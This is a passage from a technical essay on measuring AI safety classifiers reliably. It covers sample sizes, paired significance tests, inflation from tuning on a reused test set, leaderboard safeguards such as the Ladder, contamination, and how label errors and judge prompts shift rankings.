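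The ranking pools all seven sets, so a draw of 50 cases per set contains 350 cases and a draw of 100 contains 700. Single sets rank the classifiers much less reliably, even at their full size of about 200 cases. Only two of the seven reproduce the overall order by accuracy. On XSTest, for example, Qwen2.5-7B comes first with 89.5% and OLMo-2-7B second with 87.5%, ahead of Gemma-2-9B with 83%. The sets also test different things, so some of these reversals may be real.

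The models' F1 scores are also unusually far apart, ranging from 44% to 82%, and the smallest gap between adjacent models is 3.1 points. Published rankings of dedicated classifiers often have gaps of a point or less near the top. If two classifiers disagreed on 15% of cases, detecting a one-point gap in accuracy would take about 11,800 cases, or 1,700 from each of the seven sets.

The third reason is the subsampling itself. Each small sample comes from the same 200 cases per set that produced the full result, so it must approach that result as it grows. At 200 the agreement is 100% by construction. Let σ² be the variance of a paired difference on one case, n the number of cases drawn from each set and N the full number. The variance of the gap around its value in the full data is proportional to:

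for a subsample: σ²(1/n − 1/N)

for a new set of cases: σ²(1/n + 1/N)

With a full set of 200 cases, results from new sets of 100 have three times the variance around the full result that subsamples of 100 have. This equals the variance for subsamples of 50, because 1/100 + 1/200 = 1/50 − 1/200. The 92% that Hu found at 50 is therefore a rough estimate of how often new sets of 100 cases would reproduce his order. The 100% that he found at 100 means only that subsamples of half his cases gave the same order as the full set.

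Even so, the order may well be right. Gemma-2-9B leads Qwen2.5-7B by 3.2 points in accuracy on about 1,400 cases. Because their error rates differ, the two models disagree on at least 15% of cases, and they would disagree on about 31% if their errors were unrelated. McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.002 at 15% disagreement and 0.03 at 31%. Hu has released every verdict, so anyone can run the test and find the actual p-value.

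The subsampling also leaves out the dedicated classifiers, two of which are much closer in accuracy. On the six sets that Hu used for them, about 1,200 cases, Aegis 7B has an average accuracy of 82.3% and Llama Guard 3 8B has 80.4%. But Llama Guard 3 wrongly flags 4.8% of safe cases and misses 34.5% of unsafe ones, while Aegis wrongly flags 18.7% and misses 16.7%. These error rates mean that the two must disagree on at least 16% of cases, so the p-value for the accuracy gap can't be lower than about 0.09.

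### Gaps, cases and verdicts

The table lists selected pairs from the four studies, ordered by accuracy gap. "Clear" means the difference remains statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction within its own group of comparisons.

| Pair | Study | Cases | Gap | Disagreement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier and word-and-character version | Majhi and colleagues | 5,924 | 0.1 | 1.3% | Not separable |
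| Word-based and character-based classifiers | Majhi and colleagues | 5,924 | 0.5 | 2.4% | Lost after correction |
| PromptGuard and Mamba-130M | Majhi and colleagues | 3,296 | 0.7 | 4.2% | Not separable on accuracy; opposite errors |
| LightGBM and word-based classifier | Majhi and colleagues | 5,924 | 0.7 | 2.5% | Clear as tested; error counts conflict |
| LightGBM and random forest | Majhi and colleagues | 5,924 | 1.3 | 2.3% | Clear |
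| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeAction | *OSGuard* | 324 | 2.2 | 27% | Not separable |
| Qwen3Guard-8B and WildGuard-7B | Young | 1,445 | 2.5 | Not reported | Reported as clear; needs 8.3% or less |
| GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | *OSGuard* | 324 | 3.1 | 32% | Not separable |
| Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B | Hu | about 1,400 | 3.2 | 15% to 31% | Probably real; no paired test |
| Qwen3Guard-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | Young | 1,445 | 4.3 | Not reported | Almost certainly clear |
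| GPT 5.1 and DeAction | *OSGuard* | 324 | 5.3 | 43% | Not separable |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT 5.1 | *OSGuard* | 324 | 16.6 | 32% | Clear |
| Mamba-130M and WildGuard-7B | Majhi and colleagues | 5,924 | 31 | 35% | Clear |

LightGBM's 1.3-point lead over the random forest is clear, but GPT 5.1's 5.3-point lead over DeAction is not. The LightGBM comparison had 18 times as many cases and about one eighteenth of the disagreement rate. Neither a minimum gap nor a minimum number of cases would have correctly identified which lead was clear without the number of disagreements.

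## Tuning repeatedly against the same test set

Every interval and test so far assumes that the test cases did not influence the classifier, but developers often break this assumption. A team might try several prompts, thresholds, training mixtures and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training), score each version on XSTest and publish the best result. The winning version scores highest partly because it happens to suit those 450 prompts, so its published score is too high on average.

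This test-set reuse is common elsewhere in machine learning. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists published code and papers that choose settings by their score on the same data used for the reported result. Its examples include the official PyTorch script for training image classifiers and the fine-tuning of the language model BERT on GLUE.

### The best of a hundred equal variants

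Suppose a developer builds 100 variants of a classifier, all with a true accuracy of 85%, and their errors are unrelated. On 450 cases, each score has a standard error of 1.68 points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard errors above the mean, so the best variant scores about 4 points too high, getting about 401 cases right. The usual 95% confidence interval for 401 out of 450 runs from 85.9% to 91.7%, which excludes the true accuracy of 85%.

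For k equally good variants with unrelated errors, the formula is:

inflation = e(k) × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here e(k) is the average maximum of k standard normal draws, which is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

Real variants of one classifier share most of their errors, so much of their luck cancels out, as in any paired comparison. Picking the highest score exploits only the luck that differs between variants. The difference between two equally accurate variants has a variance of D/n, where D is the disagreement rate, and each variant contributes half of it. If all pairs disagree equally often, the formula becomes:

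inflation = e(k) × √(D/2n)

When errors are unrelated and accuracy is 85%, D is 25.5% and the two formulas agree. The table gives the inflation in percentage points for a test set of 450 cases.

| Variants tried | Unrelated errors (25.5% disagreement) | 10% disagreement | 2% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

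Moving a threshold slightly changes only the verdicts on borderline cases, so a search over nearby thresholds inflates the score very little. Variants with different training data or base models probably disagree more often. For recall, n is the number of unsafe cases. On ToxicChat's 362 toxic prompts, the best of 100 unrelated variants, each with a true recall of 85%, would score 4.7 points too high.

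Selecting by test score can still find a better classifier. Suppose the variants' true accuracies also differ, with a standard deviation of 1.68 points, the same size as the standard error. The best of 100 unrelated variants then scores about 6 points above the average variant. Half of that lead is luck, so the chosen classifier is about 3 points more accurate than the average variant, and its test score overstates its accuracy by about 3 points.

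### Choices that depend on earlier scores

If the developer fixes all k variants before seeing any scores, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the error, whatever the variants are:

probability that any score is wrong by more than ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2nε²)

With 450 cases and 100 variants, all the scores are within 9.6 points of their true values with at least 95% probability. With 10,000 variants, that limit rises to 12.0 points. The limit grows only roughly as the square root of (log k)/n, where k is the number of variants and n is the number of cases.

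In practice, developers look at each score before deciding what to try next. The bound then fails because the variants they test depend on the test cases. Mania, Miller and colleagues note in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that a simple strategy of this kind can produce an error as large as the square root of k/n.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with what they call a boosting attack on a leaderboard that hides its labels:

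1. Submit k lists of random labels.
2. Keep every list that scores at least 50%.
3. For each case, submit the label that the majority of the kept lists give.

On 450 cases, a random list scores 50% on average, with a standard error of 2.4 points. The kept lists average about 52%, so each contains a little information about the hidden labels, and the majority vote combines it. The final list scores about 60% after 100 random submissions, 71% after 450 and 80% after 1,000, by a normal approximation. The best single list out of 100 would score only about 56%. On new cases, the method would still average 50%.

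Rounding the published scores, even to whole percentages, offers little protection because the proof works for any rounding error up to 1/√n, which is 4.7 points for 450 cases.

A safety team might build a classifier from many small parts and keep each part that raises the test score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated this kind of workflow in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They used 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 features unrelated to the labels. The simulated analyst kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the test set, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new cases.

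### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, restricts what participants can learn from a leaderboard. The organiser keeps the labels secret, chooses a step size, such as one percentage point, and handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute its score on the secret labels.
2. If the score beats the participant's best reported score by more than the step size, report it, rounded to the nearest step.
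3. Otherwise, report the old best score again.

Someone who submits random lists mostly sees the same number and can't tell which lists were slightly lucky. The proof relies on counting the possible sequences of reported scores. With a one-point step, the reported score can improve at most about 100 times, which limits the number of sequences and therefore the number of classifiers the participant could submit. The bound for fixed choices then applies to that limited list.

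The guarantee limits the gap between the reported best score and the true accuracy of the best classifier submitted so far. With k submissions and n test cases, this error is at most on the order of the cube root of log(kn)/n, so even a very large number of submissions adds little to it. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than the square root of (log k)/n.

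For small test sets, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. With 450 cases and 100 submissions, the error bound at 95% confidence exceeds 40 points, whatever the step size. Limiting the error to five points would take about 280,000 cases. These are worst-case figures, and the method can do much better in practice.

The practical version requires a new submission to beat the old best by more than one standard error of their paired difference, rather than by a fixed step. That standard error is about 1.5 points on 450 cases if the two submissions disagree on 10% of them. In Blum and Hardt's simulations, the boosting attack biased this version's scores only slightly. They also applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests, and the ranking barely changed.

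The Ladder withholds the scores of submissions that don't improve enough, which may frustrate developers. A participant can also weaken it by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, suits a developer who has a training set and a separate secret test set, or holdout. Each time the developer asks for a classifier's accuracy, the algorithm compares its scores on the two sets:

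1. If they differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added to the comparison, return the training score.
2. If they differ by more, return the holdout score with noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget.
3. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The developer learns almost nothing about the holdout as long as the training score is accurate. When it isn't, the noise hides any single case's influence. With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true accuracy. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of them draw on the budget.

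The constants in the proof make this guarantee require even more cases than the Ladder's, about 55 million for 100 questions, a five-point tolerance, a budget of ten and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues don't intend these constants for direct use. In their experiment, a threshold of four points on a holdout of 10,000 cases was enough to prevent the false 63%.

Thresholdout also needs training data from the same source as the holdout, which an outside evaluator of finished classifiers rarely has. Both methods depend on keeping the labels secret, so neither can now protect WildGuardTest, ToxicChat or XSTest, whose labels are public.

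### New test sets for old benchmarks

The theory describes the worst case for reuse, but evidence from popular benchmarks is more reassuring. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had reused for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could and collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

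Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error can't explain drops this large, because the margins of error were about one point. Recht and colleagues considered whether researchers had tuned their models to the old images or whether the new images were harder.

Newer models lost less accuracy than older ones. If tuning were the main cause, they should have lost more, because their developers had more earlier results to learn from. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet set. The drop is therefore more likely due to harder images, although the researchers had tried to match the old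 ones.

The ranking largely held, but the models ranged widely in accuracy, from 83% to 98% on the old CIFAR-10 set. The top model on the old ImageNet set, at 82.9%, came third on the new one, and the fourth-placed model, at 82.5%, came first. Both had a rounded score of 72.2% on the new images. The study is good evidence that large gaps survive reuse of a test set, but it doesn't show that gaps of a few tenths of a point do.

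Kaggle's competitions allow a cleaner test, because the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public part, which supplies scores during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting, even though one competition had 35,247 submissions. Among the best submissions, the effect was usually below one percentage point of accuracy.

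The exceptions are relevant to safety testing. One competition with a large gap had only 90 public test cases. Another had about 4,000 cases, but they were brain recordings from seven people, so the effective sample size was much smaller. Roelofs and colleagues set both aside as outliers.

One reason reuse did so little damage is that the models were similar. Mania and colleagues studied 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were unrelated. By the formula for correlated variants, this much agreement reduces the inflation by a little over a third. An automated search for CIFAR-10 models, which used earlier scores to choose later candidates, also produced models that mostly made the same errors.

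Blum and Hardt suggest another reason. Researchers who use the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, and ignore the other scores, are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

### Smaller test sets and closer rankings

These results don't transfer directly to safety classifiers, mainly because safety test sets are much smaller. The ImageNet set that researchers reused has 50,000 images. If variants disagree on 15% of cases, the best of 1,000 equally good variants scores 0.4 points too high on 50,000 cases, 2.1 on WildGuardTest and 4.2 on XSTest. The formula therefore predicts the lack of visible overfitting on ImageNet, which is little reassurance about a set with 450 cases.

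Safety classification also usually has only two classes, while ImageNet has 1,000. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that reusing a test set causes less overfitting when there are many classes. The same paper found no overtuning in about 60% of its tuning runs, so harm is not inevitable on smaller problems.

Fregonara and colleagues provide the closest evidence on small text datasets. They trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks from GLUE. In each run they tried 30 random settings for a model, then compared the setting that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on a separate validation set.

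| Dataset | Cases available for training, validation and testing | Gain from choosing on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 2,767 | 1.3 to 2.8 points |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 4,076 | 1.0 to 1.6 points |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 9,594 | 0.2 to 0.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 60,000 | 0.1 to 0.2 points |

When Fregonara and colleagues tuned all eight models for a task on the test set, the models' average scores rose by similar amounts. Across the five tasks, only two pairs of models ranked next to each other swapped places, and the best model stayed the same in every task. When they tuned only one model at a time on the test set, 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one rival.

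A paper that introduces a new safety classifier can easily resemble the second situation. The developers try many versions of their own classifier but run the published classifiers they compare against only once, with default thresholds. Even a gain of one or two points from selection would then decide many of the rankings in published tables.

The stable rankings in the first situation also come from averaging over 30 runs, each with a different split of the data. In single runs on MRPC, choosing settings on the test set changed the order of an average of 3.6 of the 28 pairs. The settings were random, so no choice depended on earlier scores. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that more adaptive tuning could cause more inflation.

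### Contamination and changes in the kind of case

Contamination affects a score through the training data, whereas reuse affects it through choices that developers make after seeing results. In the most serious form of contamination, the test cases are in the training data, and the classifier may have memorised their labels. In a milder form, the classifier has trained on other cases from the same dataset. This is a normal way to build a classifier, but the score then mainly reflects performance on that dataset's style of prompt and labelling rules.

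New cases help distinguish these causes. If a developer has reused or trained on the test cases, the score should fall on new cases made in the same way. If the classifier was trained only on the dataset's training portion, its score should stay about the same on those new cases but may fall on prompts from another source. A different kind of case can lower any classifier's score, even if its developers never saw the original test set.

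Even the best of a million unrelated variants would score only about 8 points too high on 450 cases, so choosing the variant with the highest score can't explain a fall of tens of points on new cases. The leading classifier's recall fell by more than 50 points on Young's new prompts, but these differed in style from the public ones, so the fall could come from contamination, the change in the kind of case, or both.

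Training on the same source as the test set is common among safety classifiers:

- WildGuard's developers trained it on WildGuardMix, the dataset whose test portion is WildGuardTest.
- *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes three versions of a classifier called LR-Guard. One learned from Aegis 2.0, one from WildGuardMix and one from ToxicChat, and the test sets come from the same three datasets.
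- *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes LEG, a classifier with a version that learned from the WildGuardMix training set.
- Majhi and colleagues trained Mamba-130M on prompts from the same nine sources as their main test set.

As a partial check, the LEG paper removed four randomly chosen risk topics from the training data and tested the classifier on them. Accuracy dropped notably only on copyright violations, to 62.2%. This suggests that LEG doesn't need to have seen every topic, but the test prompts still came from WildGuardMix, so the experiment doesn't measure performance on prompts from other sources.

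Mozilla.ai's registry of guardrail scores records this kind of overlap. An example entry in its documentation, *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, lists a prompt-injection classifier from the company deepset with an F1 of 0.91 on deepset's own dataset. The entry is marked "contamination=True", and a comment explains that deepset trained the classifier on that dataset.

The registry also allows comparisons only between scores that share the same dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and testing software. For example, an F1 at the threshold that maximizes it can't appear in the same column as an F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Choosing the threshold on the test set is a common form of reuse, and this rule keeps it from giving a classifier an unfair advantage. But the contamination field is only a yes or no, so it doesn't distinguish training on the test cases from training on the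 rest of the dataset. It also depends on developers disclosing their training data, and it doesn't record how many variants they tried.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In 2025, a public dispute arose over how many variants companies had tested and discarded on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for general chatbots. People on the site vote between two anonymous answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many private variants and published only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models.

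They also ran two experiments. In the first, two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. In the second, two variants of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which had submitted its own models to the leaderboard.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. It also disputed a simulation that showed gains of 100 points or more, arguing that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the ratings arbitrarily. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes the simulation inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena estimated a gain of 11 points after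 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

LMArena is right that the 17-point gap between the identical copies could be chance. The copies' intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points each, so two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company exploits the same chance variation when it publishes the best of many variants. With a standard error of 11 points, the best of 50 equal variants would gain about 24 points. LMArena's figure of an 11-point gain implies a standard error of about 5 points, so much of the disagreement is about how many votes each variant receives.

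LMArena also argued that the bias fades as new votes arrive after release. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's rating as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The argument doesn't apply to a fixed safety test set, because no new cases arrive to correct a lucky score.

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, complained that LMArena's first replies had not addressed selective publication of scores. He asked for a footnote on each top model stating how many variants its developer tested and what they scored. A similar footnote for safety classifiers would let readers estimate how much selection inflated a score. If a developer tried 100 variants that disagreed on 10% of 450 cases, a reader could subtract up to 2.6 points from the published score.

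### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to choose the classifier on one set of cases and hold back another set for a single final score. This removes the selection bias, but dividing a small test set makes the final score less precise. Splitting XSTest in half would widen the margin of error for an accuracy of 85% from 3.3 to 4.7 points. That is reasonable when choosing among 100 unrelated variants would inflate the score by 4 points, but not when the variants are nearly identical and would inflate it by only 1 point. Developers can often avoid splitting the test set by tuning on existing data meant for that purpose, such as the training half of ToxicChat.

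A locked test set also stops being locked after its first use if the result leads to further changes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends that organisers of repeated competitions keep several test sets and, after each round, turn the one just used into a validation set. This uses up a full set of labelled cases every round.

Limiting submissions is cheaper but does less to reduce the inflation that comes from picking the best-scoring variant. Cutting the number of unrelated variants from 100 to ten lowers the inflation on 450 cases only from 4.2 to 2.6 points, because the error depends on the logarithm of the number of variants. A limit works better against the boosting attack, whose score on 450 cases would fall from about 60% to 53%. Singh and colleagues suggest allowing each company at most three private variants at a time and banning companies from withdrawing scores.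 Nobody can enforce either rule on a public test set that developers can run on their own computers.

Fresh cases deal with both reuse and contamination, as long as they stay out of training data. They need new labels, and an evaluator has to rerun every classifier on them because scores on old and new cases aren't comparable. The ImageNet replication followed the original procedure carefully and still produced a test more than ten points harder. The new set also needs as many cases as any other test set would for the same comparison.

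Sequestered data, which an independent organisation holds and never releases, can stay useful for more than one round. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to NIST (2026), organisations submit unpublished datasets along with a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests. The leaderboard will include measures of uncertainty.

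AITE doesn't yet help buyers of safety classifiers. It began with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's announcement, all three tests are image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tests, but the timing depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

A safety test run this way would require developers to give an outside body access to their classifiers, and outside researchers could not inspect the cases for wrong labels. Keeping the cases secret also prevents contamination more reliably than it prevents reuse, because a developer who submits many variants still learns from each published score. The AITE overview describes a first-come, first-served queue but no limit on the number of variants per developer, so a sequestered safety test would still need a submission limit or a rule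 like the Ladder's.

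## Errors that more test cases do not remove

A larger test set reduces sampling error but does nothing about bias, an error that pushes every sample's score in the same direction. The two combine as follows:

typical error = √(standard error² + bias²)

Suppose wrong labels lower a classifier's measured accuracy from 85% to 82%. With 450 cases, the standard error is 1.8 points and the typical error, which includes the 3-point bias, is 3.5. With 45,000 cases, the standard error falls to 0.2, but the typical error is still 3.0. The larger set's 95% interval is also more misleading, because it extends only 0.4 points either side of the wrong value.

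### One wrong label in twenty

Suppose A and B classify 10,000 cases with true accuracies of 92.0% and 92.6%, as in the running example, and the annotators mislabelled 500 of the cases. On those 500, the test counts a correct verdict as an error and counts a classifier that repeats the annotators' mistake as right. If e is the share of wrong labels and r is the share of mislabelled cases on which the classifier is actually right, then:

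measured accuracy = true accuracy + e(1 − 2r)

| Wrong labels | A actually right on | B actually right on | A's score | B's score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 92.0% | 92.6% | B by 0.6 |
| 500, unrelated to the classifiers' errors | 460 of 500 | 463 of 500 | 87.8% | 88.3% | B by 0.5 |
| 500, with A sharing more of the mistakes | 420 of 500 | 463 of 500 | 88.6% | 88.3% | A by 0.3 |

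In the second row, both scores fall by more than four points, but the gap between them shrinks by only 10%. About 23% more cases would restore the lost statistical power. In the third row, A repeats 80 of the annotators' 500 mistakes and B repeats 37, which is enough to put A ahead even though it is the worse classifier.

More cases make the third situation worse, as they do with a biased language-model judge, because A's false lead looks more statistically significant. A and B give different verdicts on 6.4% of cases, whatever the labels are. At that rate of disagreement, McNemar's test gives A's lead a p-value of 0.30 with 10,000 cases and about 0.001 with 100,000. A classifier trained on labels from the same annotators could share their mistakes.

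Labelling errors lower measured recall most when unsafe cases are rare. If 7% of cases are unsafe and annotators mislabel a random 5% of all cases, 41% of the cases labelled unsafe are safe. A's measured recall drops from 85% to 52% and B's from 88% to 54%. Annotators probably mislabel obviously harmless prompts less often than this, so the real drop should be smaller.

### The HaloGuard check

*HaloGuard 1.0* (July 2026), a report on two open-weight classifiers from Astroware AI, describes a review of 1,420 of HaloGuard's apparent failures on English test sets. The reviewers concluded that 731 (51.5%) were due to wrong labels, 648 were genuine errors and 41 were too ambiguous to settle. They blamed the label for 77% of the misses but only 3% of the false alarms, which implies that they reviewed about 930 misses and 490 false alarms.

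The reviewers used HaloGuard's own "constitution" as their standard. It is a set of 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories, and the developers also used it to generate the training data. The account of the review doesn't identify the reviewers or say whether they were people or language models.

After the corrections, the smaller classifier's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1% and its F1 rose from 90.9% to 95.3%. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls the corrected figures a conservative lower bound, because the reviewers didn't check every failure and still counted the ambiguous ones as errors.

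Correcting wrong labels only among a classifier's failures can raise its score but never lower it. For example, a classifier that guesses at random on 1,000 cases, 50 of which have wrong labels, scores 50%. About 25 of the wrong labels are among its failures, and correcting those raises its score to 52.5%, although it is still guessing. Correcting the other 25, where the classifier was wrongly marked correct, would cancel the gain, but a review of failures does not include them.

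The developers also had an interest in the result, although they accepted 97% of the reviewed false alarms as real errors. They attribute the difference between misses and false alarms to annotators' tendency to label borderline cases as harmful. But the same pattern would appear if HaloGuard's policy were narrower than the policies behind the test sets, because many misses but very few false alarms would then stop counting as errors.

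The corrected false-alarm rate is hard to reconcile with the counts. The correction lowered the rate from 4.3% to 3.2%, and the report attributes almost all of this drop to misses that were relabelled as safe, which increased the number of safe cases. A drop that large would require about a third more safe cases. But 490 false alarms at a rate of 4.3% imply at least 11,000 safe cases, so about 720 relabelled misses would add only 6% and lower the rate to about 4%. The report may have averaged over test sets in a way that explains the difference.

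The check is reasonable evidence that many of HaloGuard's misses are disputable, but it can't support a ranking, because the developers published corrected scores only for their own classifiers. The smaller HaloGuard leads PolyGuard-Qwen, the strongest rival in the report, by 3.9 F1 points on the original labels. Comparing its corrected F1 of 95.3% with PolyGuard-Qwen's uncorrected 87.0% would more than double that lead, although the same corrections might also raise PolyGuard-Qwen's score. A fairer review would cover every case on which the two classifiers disagree, without telling reviewers which classifier gave which verdict. It could skip the other cases, because wrong labels there change both accuracies equally.

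### Mistakes and differences of policy

One label that the HaloGuard reviewers rejected was "harmful" for a request to paraphrase "I hate you" 20 times. HaloGuard's policy covers requests for dangerous or illegal help, and its developers want it to score a bare insult near zero. An annotator told to mark toxic messages could reasonably label the same prompt harmful. Neither the reviewers nor the annotator would be mistaken, and a second annotator with the same instructions would probably choose the same label.

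*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit that found this problem in several public test sets, including WildGuard's. In the paper's system, also called CourtGuard, two language-model agents debate whether a response breaks a written policy and a third decides. The researchers reviewed cases where the system, applying policies from OpenAI and the industry group MLCommons, contradicted the existing label. They changed a label only if three human auditors all agreed with the system's reasoning.

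They say many of WildGuard's labels changed because the definitions differ. WildGuard has separate labels for a harmful prompt, a harmful response and a refusal, while CourtGuard gives one verdict on the whole exchange. A response that starts with a refusal and then supplies the harmful information counts as a refusal under one label and as harmful under another. WildGuard and the two policies also set different thresholds for subjects such as cybersecurity, where the same information can be used for attack or defence.

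On ToxicChat, the auditors changed 39 of 270 labels (14.4%). Some of these cases had a toxic prompt but an empty response. Suleymanov and colleagues judged responses, so they labeled these cases safe because an empty response can't help anyone do harm. The original "toxic" label is still right for an input guard, which judges the prompt.

The audit reversed the ranking of two systems tested on 1,785 cases from eight test sets. On the original labels, the version of CourtGuard built on the language model GPT-OSS-20B, with two rounds of debate, was right on 1,527 cases, and a system in which several copies of Llama 3 70B vote was right on 1,529. On the new labels, CourtGuard was right on 1,619 and the voting system on 1,593, so CourtGuard went from two cases behind to 26 ahead. Since CourtGuard gained 92 cases, the auditors must have changed at least 5% of the labels.

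As in the HaloGuard review, the selection of cases favours the developers' own system. Every label change began with a disagreement between CourtGuard and the old label, so wrong labels that CourtGuard agreed with stayed in place. Requiring three people to agree makes each change more credible but doesn't correct this selection bias.

Extra annotators reduce careless labelling errors, but if they all follow a policy that the buyer doesn't share, their agreement gives no information about how well the classifiers perform under the buyer's policy. The buyer needs labels made under its own policy, at least for the cases on which the candidate classifiers disagree.

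### The template around the prompt

Many classifiers are language models that receive the text they judge inside a template of instructions. Besides his main comparison, Young ran five classifiers with seven templates each on the same 1,445 prompts. Five templates came from the classifiers' own developers, one came from another classifier, and one was a minimal generic version.

| Classifier | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Range | Accuracy with its own template |
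|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8% | 86.8% | 1.0 | 85.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.1% | 82.3% | 1.2 | 81.1% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.1% | 62.4% | 3.3 | 60.2% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 54.3% | 61.1% | 6.8 | 60.4% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 48.6% | 69.3% | 20.7 | 63.2% |

Qwen3Guard came first and Granite-Guardian second with every template. The order of the other three changed repeatedly, with ShieldGemma-2B third with four templates and last with two. No classifier got its best score with its own template, so using each developer's recommended format doesn't guarantee the best scores.

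Part of the variation comes from the format of the answers. Between 13% and 21% of Nemotron's outputs were not recognisable verdicts, so better parsing might change its score. Young suggests that classifiers that are less sensitive to templates may generalise better. But five classifiers are too few to establish that, and Qwen3Guard, the least sensitive of the five, lost the most accuracy on his new prompts.

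### When a classifier is the measuring tool

Two further studies rank chat models instead of safety classifiers. They use a safety classifier, or a general language model acting as one, to decide which responses are harmful, so they show how much a ranking can depend on the classifier that judges the responses. They are also relevant to any test set labeled by a language model.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, April 2026) reports an experiment with 12 prompts for a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4-6. All 12 used the same definition of harm. They varied in whether they asked the judge to assess a response claim by claim or give one overall verdict, and in whether they gave it the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings. The judge assessed six chat models' responses to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test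 set.

DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, a swing of 24.2 points (interval 20.4 to 28.7). GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points. Most of the variation came from wording. For DeepSeek, three prompts with the same structure and role differed by up to 20.1 points. The interval accounts only for the choice of requests, so testing more requests would give a more precise estimate of the swing but would not reduce it.

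DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 judge prompts, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest, tying with GPT-4.1 under one of them. The ranking of the models in between was less stable. Zhang resampled the requests 1,000 times and checked whether two models changed places from one judge prompt to another. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 changed places in 84% of the samples, and Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 in 68%. MiniMax M2 changed places with GPT-4.1 in 52%, so its position is less secure than DeepSeek V3's.

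Copyright requests probably explain most of the variation. They make up a quarter of the 400 requests, and their harmful rate, averaged over the models, varied by 39.6 points between prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. An evaluator who doesn't need to measure copyright violations could expect much steadier results.

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) varied both the prompts and the scoring of five safety tests for chat models. They separated each test into a prompt set and a scorer, which consists of a judge model, its instructions and a threshold. Thirteen open chat models answered every prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same answers.

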